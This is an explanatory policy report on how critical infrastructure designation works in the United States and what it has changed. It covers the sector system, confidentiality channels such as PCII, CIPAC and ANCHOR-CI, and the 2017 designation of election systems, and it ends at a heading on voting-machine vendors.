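# What critical infrastructure designation has done to the sectors that received it

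## What critical infrastructure status is and what it changes in law

Critical infrastructure is the term governments use for the systems a country cannot easily do without, such as power grids, water supplies, payment networks, telephone lines and hospitals. Private companies own much of it, so one firm's failure can affect people who have never dealt with that firm. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a background report for members of Congress, gives the example of a fire at a small gas pumping station in rural Michigan in January 2019, on the coldest day of the year. The governor had to ask residents to turn down their thermostats to keep the gas distribution system from collapsing, and carmakers temporarily stopped production.

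Governments have responded to this mismatch between private ownership and public risk by officially designating certain industries, systems or firms as protected or specially supervised. The effects of designation vary so much that a newly designated company knows very little about what will follow. It may get private meetings with officials, free security services or binding rules, or it may get almost nothing.

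The US Congress defined critical infrastructure in a statute passed shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001 (42 U.S.C. 5195c). The term covers systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", that are "so vital to the United States" that their incapacity or destruction "would have a debilitating impact on" security, the national economy, public health or safety, or some combination of these. The definition depends only on the consequences of losing a system. It names no industry and imposes no duty on the owners of vital systems.

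Critical infrastructure status is also hard to apply to individual sites. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created in 2002, tried to compile a national list of critical assets, which grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006. Inspectors found that it included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear plants and dams. Congress then required a stricter, classified list, which held 1,404 assets by May 2021, but officials and companies told auditors that it was of little use. Most of the policy has instead dealt with whole industries, which the government calls sectors.

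### From the 1998 directive to NSM-22

Presidents, rather than Congress, built the sector system. In 1998 President Clinton signed a directive on systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government". He told agencies to work with companies as partners and to avoid increasing regulation as far as feasible. Every later revision has kept that preference for voluntary cooperation, though it has weakened in places. In 2003 President George W. Bush issued a directive that formalised sectors and their councils and concentrated on guarding sites against terrorists. President Obama replaced it in February 2013 with Presidential Policy Directive 21, which set the present list of 16 sectors and moved the emphasis from guarding particular sites to keeping services running through any hazard.

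On 30 April 2024, President Biden replaced the Obama directive with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress set up within DHS in 2018, describes the memorandum as a response to a changed threat environment in its *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience*. Biden kept the 16 sectors and made CISA's director the national coordinator for all of them. He also went beyond partnership by asking for minimum security requirements across the sectors and a list of "systemically important entities", meaning organisations whose failure could cause cascading national damage.

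The memorandum's standing is now uncertain. In the White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), President Trump gave his national security adviser 180 days to review NSM-22 and other infrastructure policies and to recommend changes or rescissions. DHS then paused its work on the memorandum, according to a status note attached to *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. As of February 2026, DHS expected final guidance no earlier than June 2026, and agencies were to start their own work only after that. The White House published its *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) that June. It calls for fewer "redundant advisory bodies", clearer roles and revised risk assessments, and it does not mention NSM-22. The White House does not appear to have published a replacement, so the memorandum seems to remain formally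 in place while much of the work under it is on hold.

### Who designates, and who does the work afterwards

The president sets the list of sectors by directive. The secretary of homeland security can add a subsector to an existing sector, as the secretary did for election systems in January 2017. Under a 2021 statute, the secretary must evaluate the list at least once every five years and recommend any changes to the president.

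Each sector has at least one lead agency, officially its "sector risk management agency". The Congressional Research Service lists them as follows.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government facilities (including the election subsector) |
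| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defence industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater |

A lead agency is the government's everyday point of contact for its sector. GAO describes the role as supplying specialist expertise, assessing the sector's risks and helping owners manage those risks. DHS leads or co-leads ten of the sixteen sectors, and CISA does most of that work.

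Companies and trade associations represent their sector to government through a sector council, which companies organise and govern themselves. It meets with a matching council of federal, state and local agencies, and the two write plans for the sector and pass on advice. Membership is voluntary, firms identify themselves as belonging to a sector, and nobody holds complete figures on how many take part.

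Information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) do more of the daily work. These membership bodies run operations centres, hold exercises and circulate warnings about threats. Their national association counted 24 members in July 2025, more than there are sectors, and they depend only loosely on official status. Food and agriculture is a designated sector, yet its centre, founded in 2002, closed in 2008 because too few companies used it, and the industry did not relaunch one until 2023. Space companies founded a centre in 2019, although space was not a designated sector.

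### What a designation may bring

Designation may bring a sector recognition and priority, services and money, legal confidentiality, and binding rules. These come from different legal sources, and a sector can have any of them without the others.

Designation can help a sector simply by recognizing it as critical. When DHS designated election systems, it gave election offices higher priority for its security help, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Designation of Election Systems as Critical Infrastructure* (2019). The decision also gave higher priority to Treasury sanctions against foreigners who attack those systems. And it brought elections under a non-binding 2015 United Nations report, in which experts from 20 countries, including Russia, agreed that states should not deliberately damage each other's critical infrastructure through cyber activity. Recognition mostly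 affects priority, but it can gain legal force when another authority adopts the list. In March 2020 CISA published guidelines on which workers were critical, to help states decide whom to exempt from pandemic closures. CISA called the guidelines advisory, but some states gave them legal force by writing them into their closure policies.

CISA has offered infrastructure owners free vulnerability scanning, intrusion monitoring, self-assessment tools and visits from security advisers. These services are voluntary and depend on each year's budget, which designation does not protect. All 16 sectors have kept their status, but for fiscal year 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress to cut CISA's staff from 3,294 to 2,324 and its spending on work with the sectors from about $100 million to under $38 million. Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies,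 a think tank, told a House subcommittee in April that CISA's own assessment found 40 per cent vacancies in key mission areas.

Separate measures protect confidentiality. The 2002 Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) programme exempts infrastructure data that companies volunteer to DHS from public records requests. The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) framework let sector councils and agencies meet in private until DHS ended it in March 2025. Geller reported on its successor, ANCHOR-CI, in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework* (July 2026).

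Critical infrastructure designation in the US does not give any agency the power to make binding rules. That power has to come from a statute. According to the Congressional Research Service, the designation of elections created no regulatory authority for DHS, which helps election offices only when they agree to it. Bills in earlier Congresses to give DHS broad authority over cybersecurity had all failed. NSM-22 refers to minimum requirements, but it did not change this. The law firm Freshfields noted in its analysis of the memorandum that agencies could create mandatory requirements only through authorities they already had. Where those fell short, Biden directed the lead agencies to draft requests to Congress for new ones.

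CISA enforced anti-terrorism standards at chemical plants under a dedicated programme until the programme's authority lapsed in July 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but the Senate never took up the bill. Chemicals remain a critical infrastructure sector, with DHS as lead agency, but after the lapse CISA could only encourage plants to keep up their existing measures. In finance, the binding rules come with a different label, which regulators apply to individual firms under a 2010 statute.

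The American label can still have legal consequences, because Congress can attach duties to it later. In 2022 Congress told CISA to write a rule requiring certain companies in the 16 sectors to report cyber incidents and ransomware. CISA's draft of April 2024 covers firms above a certain size and others that meet criteria specific to their sector, and each firm has to work out which sector it belongs to. When deciding whom the draft should cover, CISA consulted plans that the sectors had written under the voluntary partnership nearly a decade earlier. Companies that helped with those plans had no obvious way of knowing that they were describing who might later have to report. DHS was still collecting comments on the draft in early 2026.

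### How a sector joins the list

For most of the system's history no written test existed for adding a sector. Congress asked for one in the 2021 defence authorisation act, and CISA proposed it in a report that DHS (2021) sent to President Biden that November. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone*, a 2026 paper from an advocacy group that wants AI designated, summarises CISA's four conditions:

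1. The candidate hangs together as a sector: its assets, systems or networks do a shared job on which the economy, the government or the wider public relies.
2. Disrupting it would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy, or public health or safety.
3. Existing regulation, policy and governance do not adequately manage risks across the sector.
4. The sector would gain meaningfully from the coordination that a designation offers.

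The second condition repeats the statute, and many industries could make some case for meeting it. The last two are harder to meet. An industry that already answers to a strong regulator may fail the third however vital it is, so nuclear power and banking might not qualify if they applied today. The existing sectors never had to pass the test, though DHS did recommend using it to review their scope. The conditions also only guide the decision. DHS proposed that a council of senior officials from the lead agencies weigh candidates by consensus, but the president makes the final choice.

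Space systems have not become a designated sector despite a good case for including them. Montgomery's testimony notes that satellite positioning signals support crop irrigation, the timing of the power grid and financial transactions, and that one of the first Russian moves in the Ukraine war was a cyberattack on an American satellite communications company. The 2021 report found "an opportunity to designate a Space Sector and Bioeconomy Sector", subject to further review. Nextgov's *CISA Highlights Space, Bioeconomy as Possible New Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2022) took this as advice to consider both, but the Congressional Research Service says the report contemplated the new sectors without formally recommending them. Biden endorsed the report's recommendations in a letter to congressional leaders, and members introduced bills to designate space in two successive Congresses. NSM-22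 nevertheless kept the same 16 sectors, as Nextgov's *Critical infrastructure blueprint gets long-awaited update* (2024) pointed out.

The third condition may be part of the difficulty. Satellite communications already belong to the communications sector, so officials could argue that a framework exists. Montgomery disputes that this is enough. He told the subcommittee that CISA's contact with satellite companies lets it see only a fraction of what happens in orbit.

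### Judging whether status made a difference

The same four questions apply to any designated industry, from American election offices to British data centres. How did information sharing between companies and government change? What can outsiders no longer see? Did established firms gain or lose position and influence, including through any drift toward regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to favour the regulated firms? Did security practice improve? The last question matters most and is the hardest to answer, since a sector can hold many meetings and receive many warnings without its members fixing anything.

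Even where practice improved, it is difficult to attribute the improvement to the designation. Governments often designate a sector just after an attack, when those involved are already alarmed. DHS offered cybersecurity help to state election officials in August 2016, the same month the FBI announced intrusions, and most states accepted. The designation came five months later, after some of the help had already been given. Other measures also tend to arrive at about the same time. Congress appropriated $380 million for states' election administration in fiscal year 2018 and created CISA in the same year, and the effects of these measures cannot be cleanly separated from those of the designation.

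There is also no closely matched undesignated sector for comparison, because the 16 designated sectors cover so much of the economy that few industries of similar importance fall outside them. Space, the nearest candidate, is partly covered. Comparisons within a sector are sometimes possible. In oil and gas, the Congressional Research Service finds that companies have been most active in voluntary security partnerships in heavily regulated segments such as offshore drilling, while the less regulated onshore business seems to have produced nothing comparable. Both segments have the same designation, which hints that regulation, or the prospect of it, does more than designation to get companies to participate, although offshore drilling differs from onshore in many other ways.

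Older studies cited by the Congressional Research Service had similar findings. A 2013 study found that fewer than half of the 16 sectors had strong communities engaged in the partnership. These communities were strongest where there was already a strong trade or professional association and members faced a specific threat to their own business. A 2011 study found that companies relied most on their own cost-benefit analysis when deciding whether to invest in reducing risk. Many owners also believed that government would, or should, cover the costs that a terrorist attack on their facilities imposed on everyone else.

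Better measurement would help, but the lead agencies have mostly not done it. In 2014 GAO told Congress that DHS did not systematically record why companies accepted or refused its security surveys, or whether surveyed companies then made improvements. A 2023 GAO review of the lead agencies for all 16 sectors found that only the Environmental Protection Agency, which leads on water, had procedures to track and assess whether its efforts worked. Officials at other agencies blamed the voluntary nature of the partnership and a shortage, or complete lack, of dedicated funding. According to Montgomery, several GAO reports have urged lead agencies to find out how well their sectors are implementing security standards, and most agencies have not done so. In 2021 GAO recommended that CISA assess the effectiveness of its support to the communications sector, and that recommendation was still open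 in April 2026.

The White House ordered lead agencies to assess the risks of AI in their sectors within 90 days, and they produced 17 assessments. All of them identified uses of AI, but none measured the level of risk, which requires estimating both how likely an event is and how much harm it would do.

Because so little has been measured, much of the favourable evidence is testimony from participants. In February 2025, for instance, the National Association of Secretaries of State wrote to DHS praising CISA's services to election offices. The letter is good evidence that officials valued the help, but it cannot show how much harder their systems had become to break into.

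## The confidential channels between companies and government

A company that finds a weakness in its security has good reasons not to tell a federal agency. A journalist might get the details through a public records request, a regulator might act on them, and customers might use them in a lawsuit. American law tries to remove those worries with separate protections for documents, meetings and technical data about attacks. The protection for meetings ended in March 2025, and the almost sixteen months DHS took to replace it give some idea of what companies do without it.

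### A document in the protected information programme

A water utility that commissions a study of which pumping stations would cut off a city if they failed can give DHS a copy under the protected information programme (PCII), either directly or through its sharing centre. The U.S. Code treats both routes as voluntary submission, so long as the agency has not used legal powers to demand the material. In lawsuits under the securities laws, the definition of voluntary submission excludes certain securities filings, so companies cannot use the programme to shelter them.

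The utility must attach a written statement claiming protection. Staff at the programme's office then check whether the study qualifies. If it does, they mark it, give it an identification number and write to the utility to confirm. If it does not, they destroy or return it, as the utility has asked, according to CISA's *Submit Critical Infrastructure Information (CII) for Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Protection*.

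Few people can see PCII, but some of them work outside DHS. According to CISA's *PCII Program Frequently Asked Questions*, access is limited to government employees and contractors, at any level from federal to tribal, who have homeland security duties and complete the programme's training every year.

Under the U.S. Code, the programme's exemption from public records requests also covers the identity of whoever submitted the study.

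The statute, as OpenJurist's *Part B* reproduces it, also lifts the rules on private contacts with decision-makers, so the utility could give the study to officials deciding a matter that affects the utility without the disclosure those rules would normally require. If the utility submitted the study in good faith, no agency, state authority or private party may use it directly in a civil suit without the utility's written consent.

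The protection covers only the copy in government hands, so a plaintiff can still try to get the utility's own copy through the courts. The statute also lets officials use the material in criminal investigations and show it to Congress. According to the PCII Program's *PCII Protections from Disclosure*, a DHS page archived in 2016, a few state courts had discussed the protections as a side issue and none had overturned them.

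### A meeting under CIPAC

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 applies when an agency regularly meets the same outsiders to get their collective advice. It requires public notice, open meetings and public access to the papers. In October 2005, *Council Calls for FACA Exemption* (Carlson, 2005) reported that industry executives on a presidential advisory council wanted an exemption for infrastructure companies. DHS granted one the following March when it set up CIPAC under section 871 of the Homeland Security Act, which lets the secretary create advisory committees outside the 1972 act. Under the U.S. Code, such a committee ends after two years unless the secretary extends it, which can be done repeatedly without limit.

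Before a CIPAC meeting, the organisers sent an agenda to a designated CISA official, who checked that the meeting was meant to produce agreed advice on infrastructure security and signed a notice saying so. CISA then posted a short version online, except in emergencies. A second CISA employee attended the meeting, confirmed that both the companies' council and the government's were present, and kept out anyone who was not on the roster. According to CISA's (2024) guide for participants, invited outside experts could supply facts but could not help form the group's recommendations. Registered lobbyists could take part if they represented a member organisation.

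Under DHS's *Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council Charter* (2022), participants could not share what they heard with the press without written permission, or use it to win government contracts. CISA kept a record of who attended, what they discussed and what they recommended. Recommendations went to the responsible federal official, who did not have to follow them.

Those records stayed subject to public records law, but a request could fail because the law exempts trade secrets and classified material, among other things. A state official's copy came under that state's own records law, and some states had no explicit protection for infrastructure information. In practice, outsiders had little information to help them decide which records to request. CISA's *energy sector working groups meeting agendas* lists the agendas for eight meetings of one energy task force between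 January and May 2022.

Federal law requires agencies to make rules in the open, so CISA told participants that closed meetings were "not necessarily the appropriate forum" for discussing future regulation. But agencies could use the meetings to ask council members for feedback on a draft rule before the public knew about it.

The exemption mattered only for meetings that sought agreed advice. An agency could brief companies on a threat without using CIPAC, so CIPAC's closure did not remove that option.

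### Automated sharing of threat data

The 2015 sharing law covers technical data, such as the internet addresses that attackers use or malware signatures. CISA's *Non-Federal Entity Guidance* (2024) describes it as giving companies and governments at every level more authority to share this data with one another. The law protects companies that follow its rules from lawsuits over the sharing, and it allows competitors to exchange the data without breaching antitrust law.

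CISA runs a free system, Automated Indicator Sharing, that passes cyber threat indicators between participants' computers. The evidence of its value is poor. DHS's inspector general found in 2020 that participation and volume had grown, but that the data often lacked the context recipients needed to act on them. In 2024 the inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93 per cent between 2020 and 2022, partly because a major federal contributor had stopped supplying them, so the drop is weak evidence that companies lost interest. Neither audit could show how many attacks the data had stopped.

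John Riggi of the American Hospital Association told Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, that industry relies on government for foreign intelligence and for threat information it would otherwise have to buy. Small operators with limited security budgets depend on this information most.

### What stopped after March 2025

The official reason for Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's decision to end CIPAC was that it was one of eight advisory committees that had each "fulfilled its purpose" (Friedman, 2025, *Noem moves to disband current structure for coordinating with critical infrastructure partners*).

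The best account of what followed is from Cybersecurity Dive, which interviewed 14 representatives of the health, water, energy and telecoms sectors later that year, along with former officials. Most spoke anonymously, and their industries wanted CIPAC back, so they had some reason to stress the damage, but the details they gave are specific. Oil and gas companies stopped sharing their cyber groups' work with the government and cancelled their spring meeting with officials because they did not know what they could safely disclose. Telecoms companies paused research on using AI to analyse threats and froze a project with the National Security Agency on state-backed attacks. Senior meetings of a joint task force on technology supply chains were cancelled week after week.

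Other channels kept going. Health-ISAC, the health sector's sharing centre, described only a "minor hit" to information sharing, with alerts from CISA and the FBI arriving a little more slowly. The hospital association's contact with the FBI remained strong. CISA and the intelligence agencies continued a monthly classified briefing for cleared industry staff, which one water representative thought better than the older arrangement. Sharing centres are private bodies and never needed CIPAC to operate, though the election centre relied on federal funding and lost it.

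The space industry has an information-sharing centre, Space ISAC, although the industry has not been designated critical infrastructure. Visner (2026), who chairs the centre's board, told a House subcommittee in April that Space ISAC had more than 120 members, a watch centre in Colorado Springs and agreements with several US agencies. Members provide most of its funding.

The effects of ending CIPAC are hard to separate from those of the cuts that came with it. By mid-2025 the Trump administration had pushed out roughly a third of CISA's staff, including many of the regional advisers whom water operators had been trained to call. Federal travel limits kept officials away from industry events, and the health department stopped its regular, sometimes weekly, meetings with its sector. These losses probably explain the slower alerts and thinner briefings, since neither needed CIPAC's exemption.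 The oil and gas companies, however, tied their refusal to share information directly to the missing protections, which is the clearest sign that the exemption itself mattered.

Montgomery told the same subcommittee that the president's budget for fiscal year 2027 would cut a further $707 million from CISA, which he said was already running at less than half its capacity. Alger (2026) reported in *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* that the agency would roll back some of its services. By November CISA had picked about 100 companies for direct talks on hardening their systems, according to Starks (2026) in *How CISA is prioritizing companies for talks about security improvements*. Concentrating on the most important firms is a sensible use of a smaller staff, but it means that a small utility's designation counts for less than it did.

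Industry set up its own body, the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, which Geller (2026) described in May in *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection*. Its main aim is to change how the country plans for a major cyber crisis. The Alliance plans regional trials of incident response and common procedures for keeping vital services running, according to CyberMaterial, a cybersecurity news site. Brian Harrell, a former senior CISA official, warned there that industry groups acting without federal oversight lack government intelligence and antitrust immunity. In September the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure (2026) announced that it was adding members and involving more chief executives.

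### The 2015 sharing law on short extensions

Congress let the 2015 sharing law expire at the end of September 2025. Some companies said they would keep sharing and others would not say, according to *Cyber information sharing must be fixed* (2026), published by FDD, the think tank where Montgomery works. Congress revived the law until 30 January 2026 and then extended it to 30 September. It has since extended the law to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026), the fourth expiry date in under fifteen months.

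A coalition of 35 groups from banking, utilities and other industries wants Congress to extend the protections through 2035 as part of the annual defence bill, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in November in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. In the Senate, homeland security committee chair Rand Paul will not accept a long renewal without a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

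The uncertainty also affects the 2022 incident-reporting law. Heather Hogsett of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, said in CyberScoop's *Trade groups worry information sharing will worsen without critical infrastructure panel* that the 2022 law depends on the 2015 one. The reporting rule was still a draft early this year. Once it takes effect, the companies it covers will have to report serious incidents whether or not they trust the government with the details. Because those reports would not be voluntary, the protected information programme would not cover them, so Congress wrote separate confidentiality protections into the 2022 law.

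### ANCHOR-CI

DHS established ANCHOR-CI on 1 July 2026, under the same section 871 power and with the same exemption from the open-meetings law. It runs for two years and the secretary can renew it. CISA must post an agenda for each meeting but keeps the meetings closed, according to AFCEA's *CISA Establishes New Advisory Council To Strengthen Critical Infrastructure*. There are four kinds of council:

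- Sector councils continue the old pairing of a companies' council with a government one.
- Cross-sector councils deal with threats or dependencies that affect several sectors at once.
- Industry councils serve industries that do not fit within a single sector.
- Regional councils bring together operators and officials in one part of the country.

The bigger change is who controls membership. Under CIPAC, companies organised their own councils, and the lead agency only confirmed each year that a council was balanced. CISA's director now approves members and can remove them. A former CISA official welcomed the new framework in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration*. In his experience, membership of the old councils could stagnate, newcomers faced barriers that varied by sector, and advice was uneven in quality. On his account, the old system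 favoured the firms already inside. The new one moves the power to exclude from those firms to CISA, and a company may hesitate to criticise an agency that can remove it. Another former CISA official, Kelly Rae Murray, raises a milder version of this worry in HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*, that federal control could take away the independence that made the councils useful.

Murray also points out that cloud providers, data centre operators, space companies and advanced technology firms did not fit naturally into the sector system. Industry councils could give them a place. An industry may now be able to get regular private meetings with officials without being designated, which would remove one of the practical reasons for seeking the status. DHS had already used section 871 this way in April 2024, when it set up a board to advise it on AI in critical infrastructure and exempted the board from the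 open-meetings law (DHS, 2024).

### Whether CIPAC ever gave liability protection

Industry's main complaint about ANCHOR-CI is that it lacks CIPAC's legal shield. Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* describes the old framework as protecting participants from antitrust and regulatory exposure. WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026) makes the same complaint. In CyberScoop's *Sources* (January 2026), a former DHS official said that the 2015 law covers only "one to one" conversations between a company and the government, whereas CIPAC protected a company speaking to many agencies and competitors at once.

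CIPAC's 2022 charter does not support this, since it contains no clause on liability or antitrust. It exempts the council's activities from the open-meetings law and directs participants who want a document protected to mark it under whichever other federal law applies, such as the protected information programme or the rules on cyber threat indicators. The 2015 law is also not limited to one-to-one conversations, since CISA's guidance describes sharing among private companies as well as with government. FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026) concludes that ANCHOR-CI preserves CIPAC's legal protections, which fits the charter better than the industry accounts do.

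Companies may still have lost a confidential setting where executives could talk frankly about where their systems are weak. Such conversations go well beyond the technical indicators that the 2015 law protects. CIPAC meetings were closed, a federal official checked that the rules were followed, and participants were barred from repeating what people said. After nearly twenty years, lawyers used to those conditions may have come to treat them as legal protection. The July notice leaves out much of this detail, including meeting procedures and ethics rules, which Murray expects CISA to put into later bylaws. If companies want immunity for group discussions, they will probably need Congress to provide it, because section 871 gives the secretary power over open-meetings requirements but not over antitrust law or private lawsuits.

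### The case against secrecy

When Congress debated the protected information programme in 2002, civil liberties and open government groups testified against a new exemption from public records law. According to the Congressional Research Service, they argued that it would hide one of DHS's most important functions and make government abuse harder to expose, and that it was unnecessary because the law already protected trade secrets and confidential business information. The service's *Critical Infrastructure Information Disclosure and Homeland Security* also reports a concern that barring the use of submissions in civil suits would shield owners from liability for pollution, unsafe products or breaches of labour law. The groups preferred a narrower Senate bill, but Congress adopted the House's wording in full.

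Industry replied that companies would not volunteer their weaknesses if the public, and therefore attackers, could read about them. The oil and gas companies' behaviour in 2025 supports this, but not conclusively, because they were also pressing for CIPAC's return and stood to gain from showing that losing it had done harm.

The case for confidentiality is much stronger for some information than for the rest. The public gains nothing from a published list of the pumping stations whose failure would cut off a city. The case is weaker for policy advice, especially comments on a rule that an agency has not yet published, but CIPAC kept both kinds of information private. Secrecy can also protect an agency from embarrassment, and CISA kept an unclassified study of weaknesses in telephone networks from the public for years. CIPAC's charter required each council to publish its own charter and membership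 list. The notice that created ANCHOR-CI does not require councils to publish membership lists, so until CISA adds that requirement to the bylaws, outsiders have less assurance than before of learning which companies take part.

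## Election systems since 2017

Congress and DHS designed the confidential channels mainly for private companies. In January 2017 DHS extended them to elections, which the states run through about 10,300 local offices (GAO, *Election Security*, 2020). DHS was responding to Russia's campaign around the 2016 presidential election, in which hackers copied voter records from Illinois's registration database and probed election systems in other states. The Senate intelligence committee later traced the activity from at least 2014 to at least 2017 and found no evidence that anyone had changed a vote.

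### The decision of 6 January 2017

Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson made the designation two weeks before he left office. *Designation of Election Infrastructure as a Subsector* placed elections inside the existing government facilities sector. The designation covered equipment storage sites, polling places and vote-counting sites, along with registration databases, voting machines and the systems used to tally, audit and publish results. Johnson promised that states requesting cybersecurity help from DHS would get priority.

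DHS promised further benefits in a question-and-answer paper it prepared for the announcement. Election officials would be able to meet the department in private under the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), get security clearances sooner and get priority over organisations outside critical infrastructure when they needed help with an attack. States, vendors and individuals could report weaknesses through the protected information programme "without fear that it will be used against them". DHS stressed that participation was voluntary and that the federal government was not taking over elections. It did not say directly whether the next administration could reverse the decision, only that sectors were set by a presidential directive and that later presidents could issue their own.

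State officials had known since August 2016 that Johnson was considering the designation, and many had told him they opposed it. DHS still planned to give the National Association of Secretaries of State, whose members are the chief election officials in most states, only one hour's notice before Johnson's public statement. In February 2017 the association passed a bipartisan resolution urging the new administration to rescind the designation, according to Votebeat's *Election officials say trust with CISA is broken* (2026). The association argued that DHS had no authority to interfere in elections, even for national security. Officials worried about new mandates, reporting duties and federal involvement in security at polling places. The Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a small federal body that helps states run elections, collected dozens of unresolved questions from administrators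 around the country.

Some state officials already distrusted DHS. Georgia's secretary of state, Brian Kemp, had refused the department's help in 2016, and that December he accused it of trying to break into his office's network. DHS's inspector general later concluded that the traffic came from an employee using the state's website to check professional licences.

President Trump's first homeland security secretary, John Kelly, kept the designation. Chris Krebs, who became CISA's first director, and Matt Masterson, who ran its election work, told state officials that the agency would help only on request. Matt Crane, then a county clerk in Colorado, told Votebeat that these limits persuaded him. He later worked for CISA as a contractor, helping counties use its services. The mandates feared early on did not come in those years, since the designation gave DHS no power to issue any.

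### Warnings, sensors and clearances

The government's warnings in 2016 had mostly failed. The Senate committee found that DHS and the FBI had sent states lists of suspicious internet addresses, but the alerts often went to IT staff and gave them no reason to take these more seriously than any other alert. In June 2017 DHS officials testified that Russian government hackers had targeted 21 states, which they did not name. DHS did not tell those states' chief election officials until 22 September, more than ten months after the election and eight months after the designation. Until then it had notified the owners of the affected systems, who were often not election officials. The September calls caused more confusion. Officials in Wisconsin and California said DHS first told them that hackers had targeted election systems, then told them that the scans had hit other state agencies.

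DHS had done little to build the subsector by July 2017, when it issued its plan for setting it up, half a year after Johnson's decision. It aimed to have basic functions running before that autumn's elections. The government council first met in October. Of its 27 members, 24 came from state and local government, which partly addressed the fear of federal control.

The election information-sharing centre followed in early 2018. The Center for Internet Security, a nonprofit, ran it with DHS money, and membership was free. GAO reported that 1,384 local jurisdictions had joined in 2018 and 2,267 by November 2019, along with all 50 states. The later figure is about 22 per cent of local election offices. Those offices probably served a much larger share of voters, because many of the offices that had not joined are very small. Wisconsin alone has more than 1,800 municipal clerks who run elections.

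The centre also ran network sensors, called Albert, which inspect traffic on a government's network and raise an alert when it matches a known threat, but do not block it. Reuters reported in August 2018 that 36 states had installed them for election systems and that only 14 sensors had been in place before the 2016 election. A few local governments came to see the devices as federal surveillance, and commissioners in Ferry County, Washington, voted in 2022 to remove theirs.

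State election officials received security clearances slowly. In March 2018, Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen told senators that about 20 of roughly 150 eligible state officials had received full clearances. By then, DHS had given others one-day access for a classified briefing. Two reviews of the 2018 elections, one by CISA and one by an outside contractor, found that classified briefings did not always include recommendations officials could act on. DHS also did not always produce an unclassified version, so a cleared official might be unable to tell the technical staff what to fix.

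Even so, when GAO interviewed election officials in eight states, those in seven said they were very satisfied with CISA's election work. All eight spoke well of the information-sharing centre, and five said relations with CISA had improved markedly since 2017. The sample was not nationally representative, but the answers suggest the bipartisan group who had objected to the designation had mostly changed their minds within three years.

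By 2024 the warnings had become more practical than the bare lists of internet addresses in 2016. Before that year's election, CISA and the sharing centre alerted officials to envelopes of white powder sent to election offices in at least 15 states, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University. A few days after the vote, the centre warned of another round of emailed bomb threats. That alert gave the source of the emails and instructions for offices that received them, according to Votebeat's *Trump's cuts to federal cybersecurity agency CISA leave election officials worried* (2025).

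### Secrecy about victims and flaws

Votebeat got that alert through a public records request, so the system's confidentiality was never complete. Outsiders had more trouble finding out which offices hackers had broken into. In April 2019 Special Counsel Robert Mueller reported that the FBI believed Russian military intelligence had got into the network of at least one Florida county. The next month the FBI briefed Governor Ron DeSantis, who announced that the number was two. He could not name the counties because he had signed a non-disclosure agreement.

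The FBI treats a hacked county as a crime victim and protects its identity, partly so that other victims will come forward. Florida's members of Congress from both parties objected that voters in those counties had a right to know. Representatives Stephanie Murphy, a Democrat, and Michael Waltz, a Republican, introduced a bill to require notification. In January 2020 the FBI changed its policy to tell a state's chief election official as well as the local victim, but it did not promise to tell the public. The designation neither caused nor ended this secrecy, because the FBI was following its ordinary rules for criminal cases. GAO likewise did not name the eight states whose officials it quoted, citing the sensitivity of their dealings with DHS.

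The longest dispute concerned Georgia, where voters and an advocacy group had sued over the security of the state's voting machines. Their expert, J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan, examined one of the touchscreen devices that Georgia had bought from Dominion Voting Systems to print voters' ballots. In a report dated July 2021, he described several ways to alter votes on it. Judge Amy Totenberg sealed the report because she feared it would help attackers.

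Halderman wanted election officials elsewhere to have his findings, since more than a dozen states used the same equipment. In early 2022 Totenberg let him send the report to CISA. CISA then asked her to delay publication until it had checked the flaws and Dominion had time to prepare fixes. By that point Dominion and Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, were calling for the report's release so that voters could judge the claims. In June 2022 CISA published an advisory that listed nine vulnerabilities, reported no evidence that anyone had exploited them and recommended defences. A redacted version of Halderman's report became public in June 2023, almost two years after he wrote it.

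MITRE, a research organisation that Dominion commissioned to assess the attacks, judged them impractical in a real election. Halderman and other security researchers replied that MITRE had assumed outsiders could not get access to the equipment, although allies of Trump had copied Georgia's election software in Coffee County in January 2021. Georgia postponed Dominion's software update until after the 2024 election.

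A court order kept the Georgia report secret, and judges can seal documents whether or not a sector is designated critical infrastructure. Designation did give a federal agency, CISA, a mandate to receive the findings, test them and warn every state that used the machines. That was useful, although CISA took about four months after receiving the report to warn the states, and the public waited another year for the report itself. Gabriel Sterling, then a senior official in Raffensperger's office, told Votebeat that he had long been sceptical of how CISA disclosed vulnerabilities.

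### The voting-machine vendors

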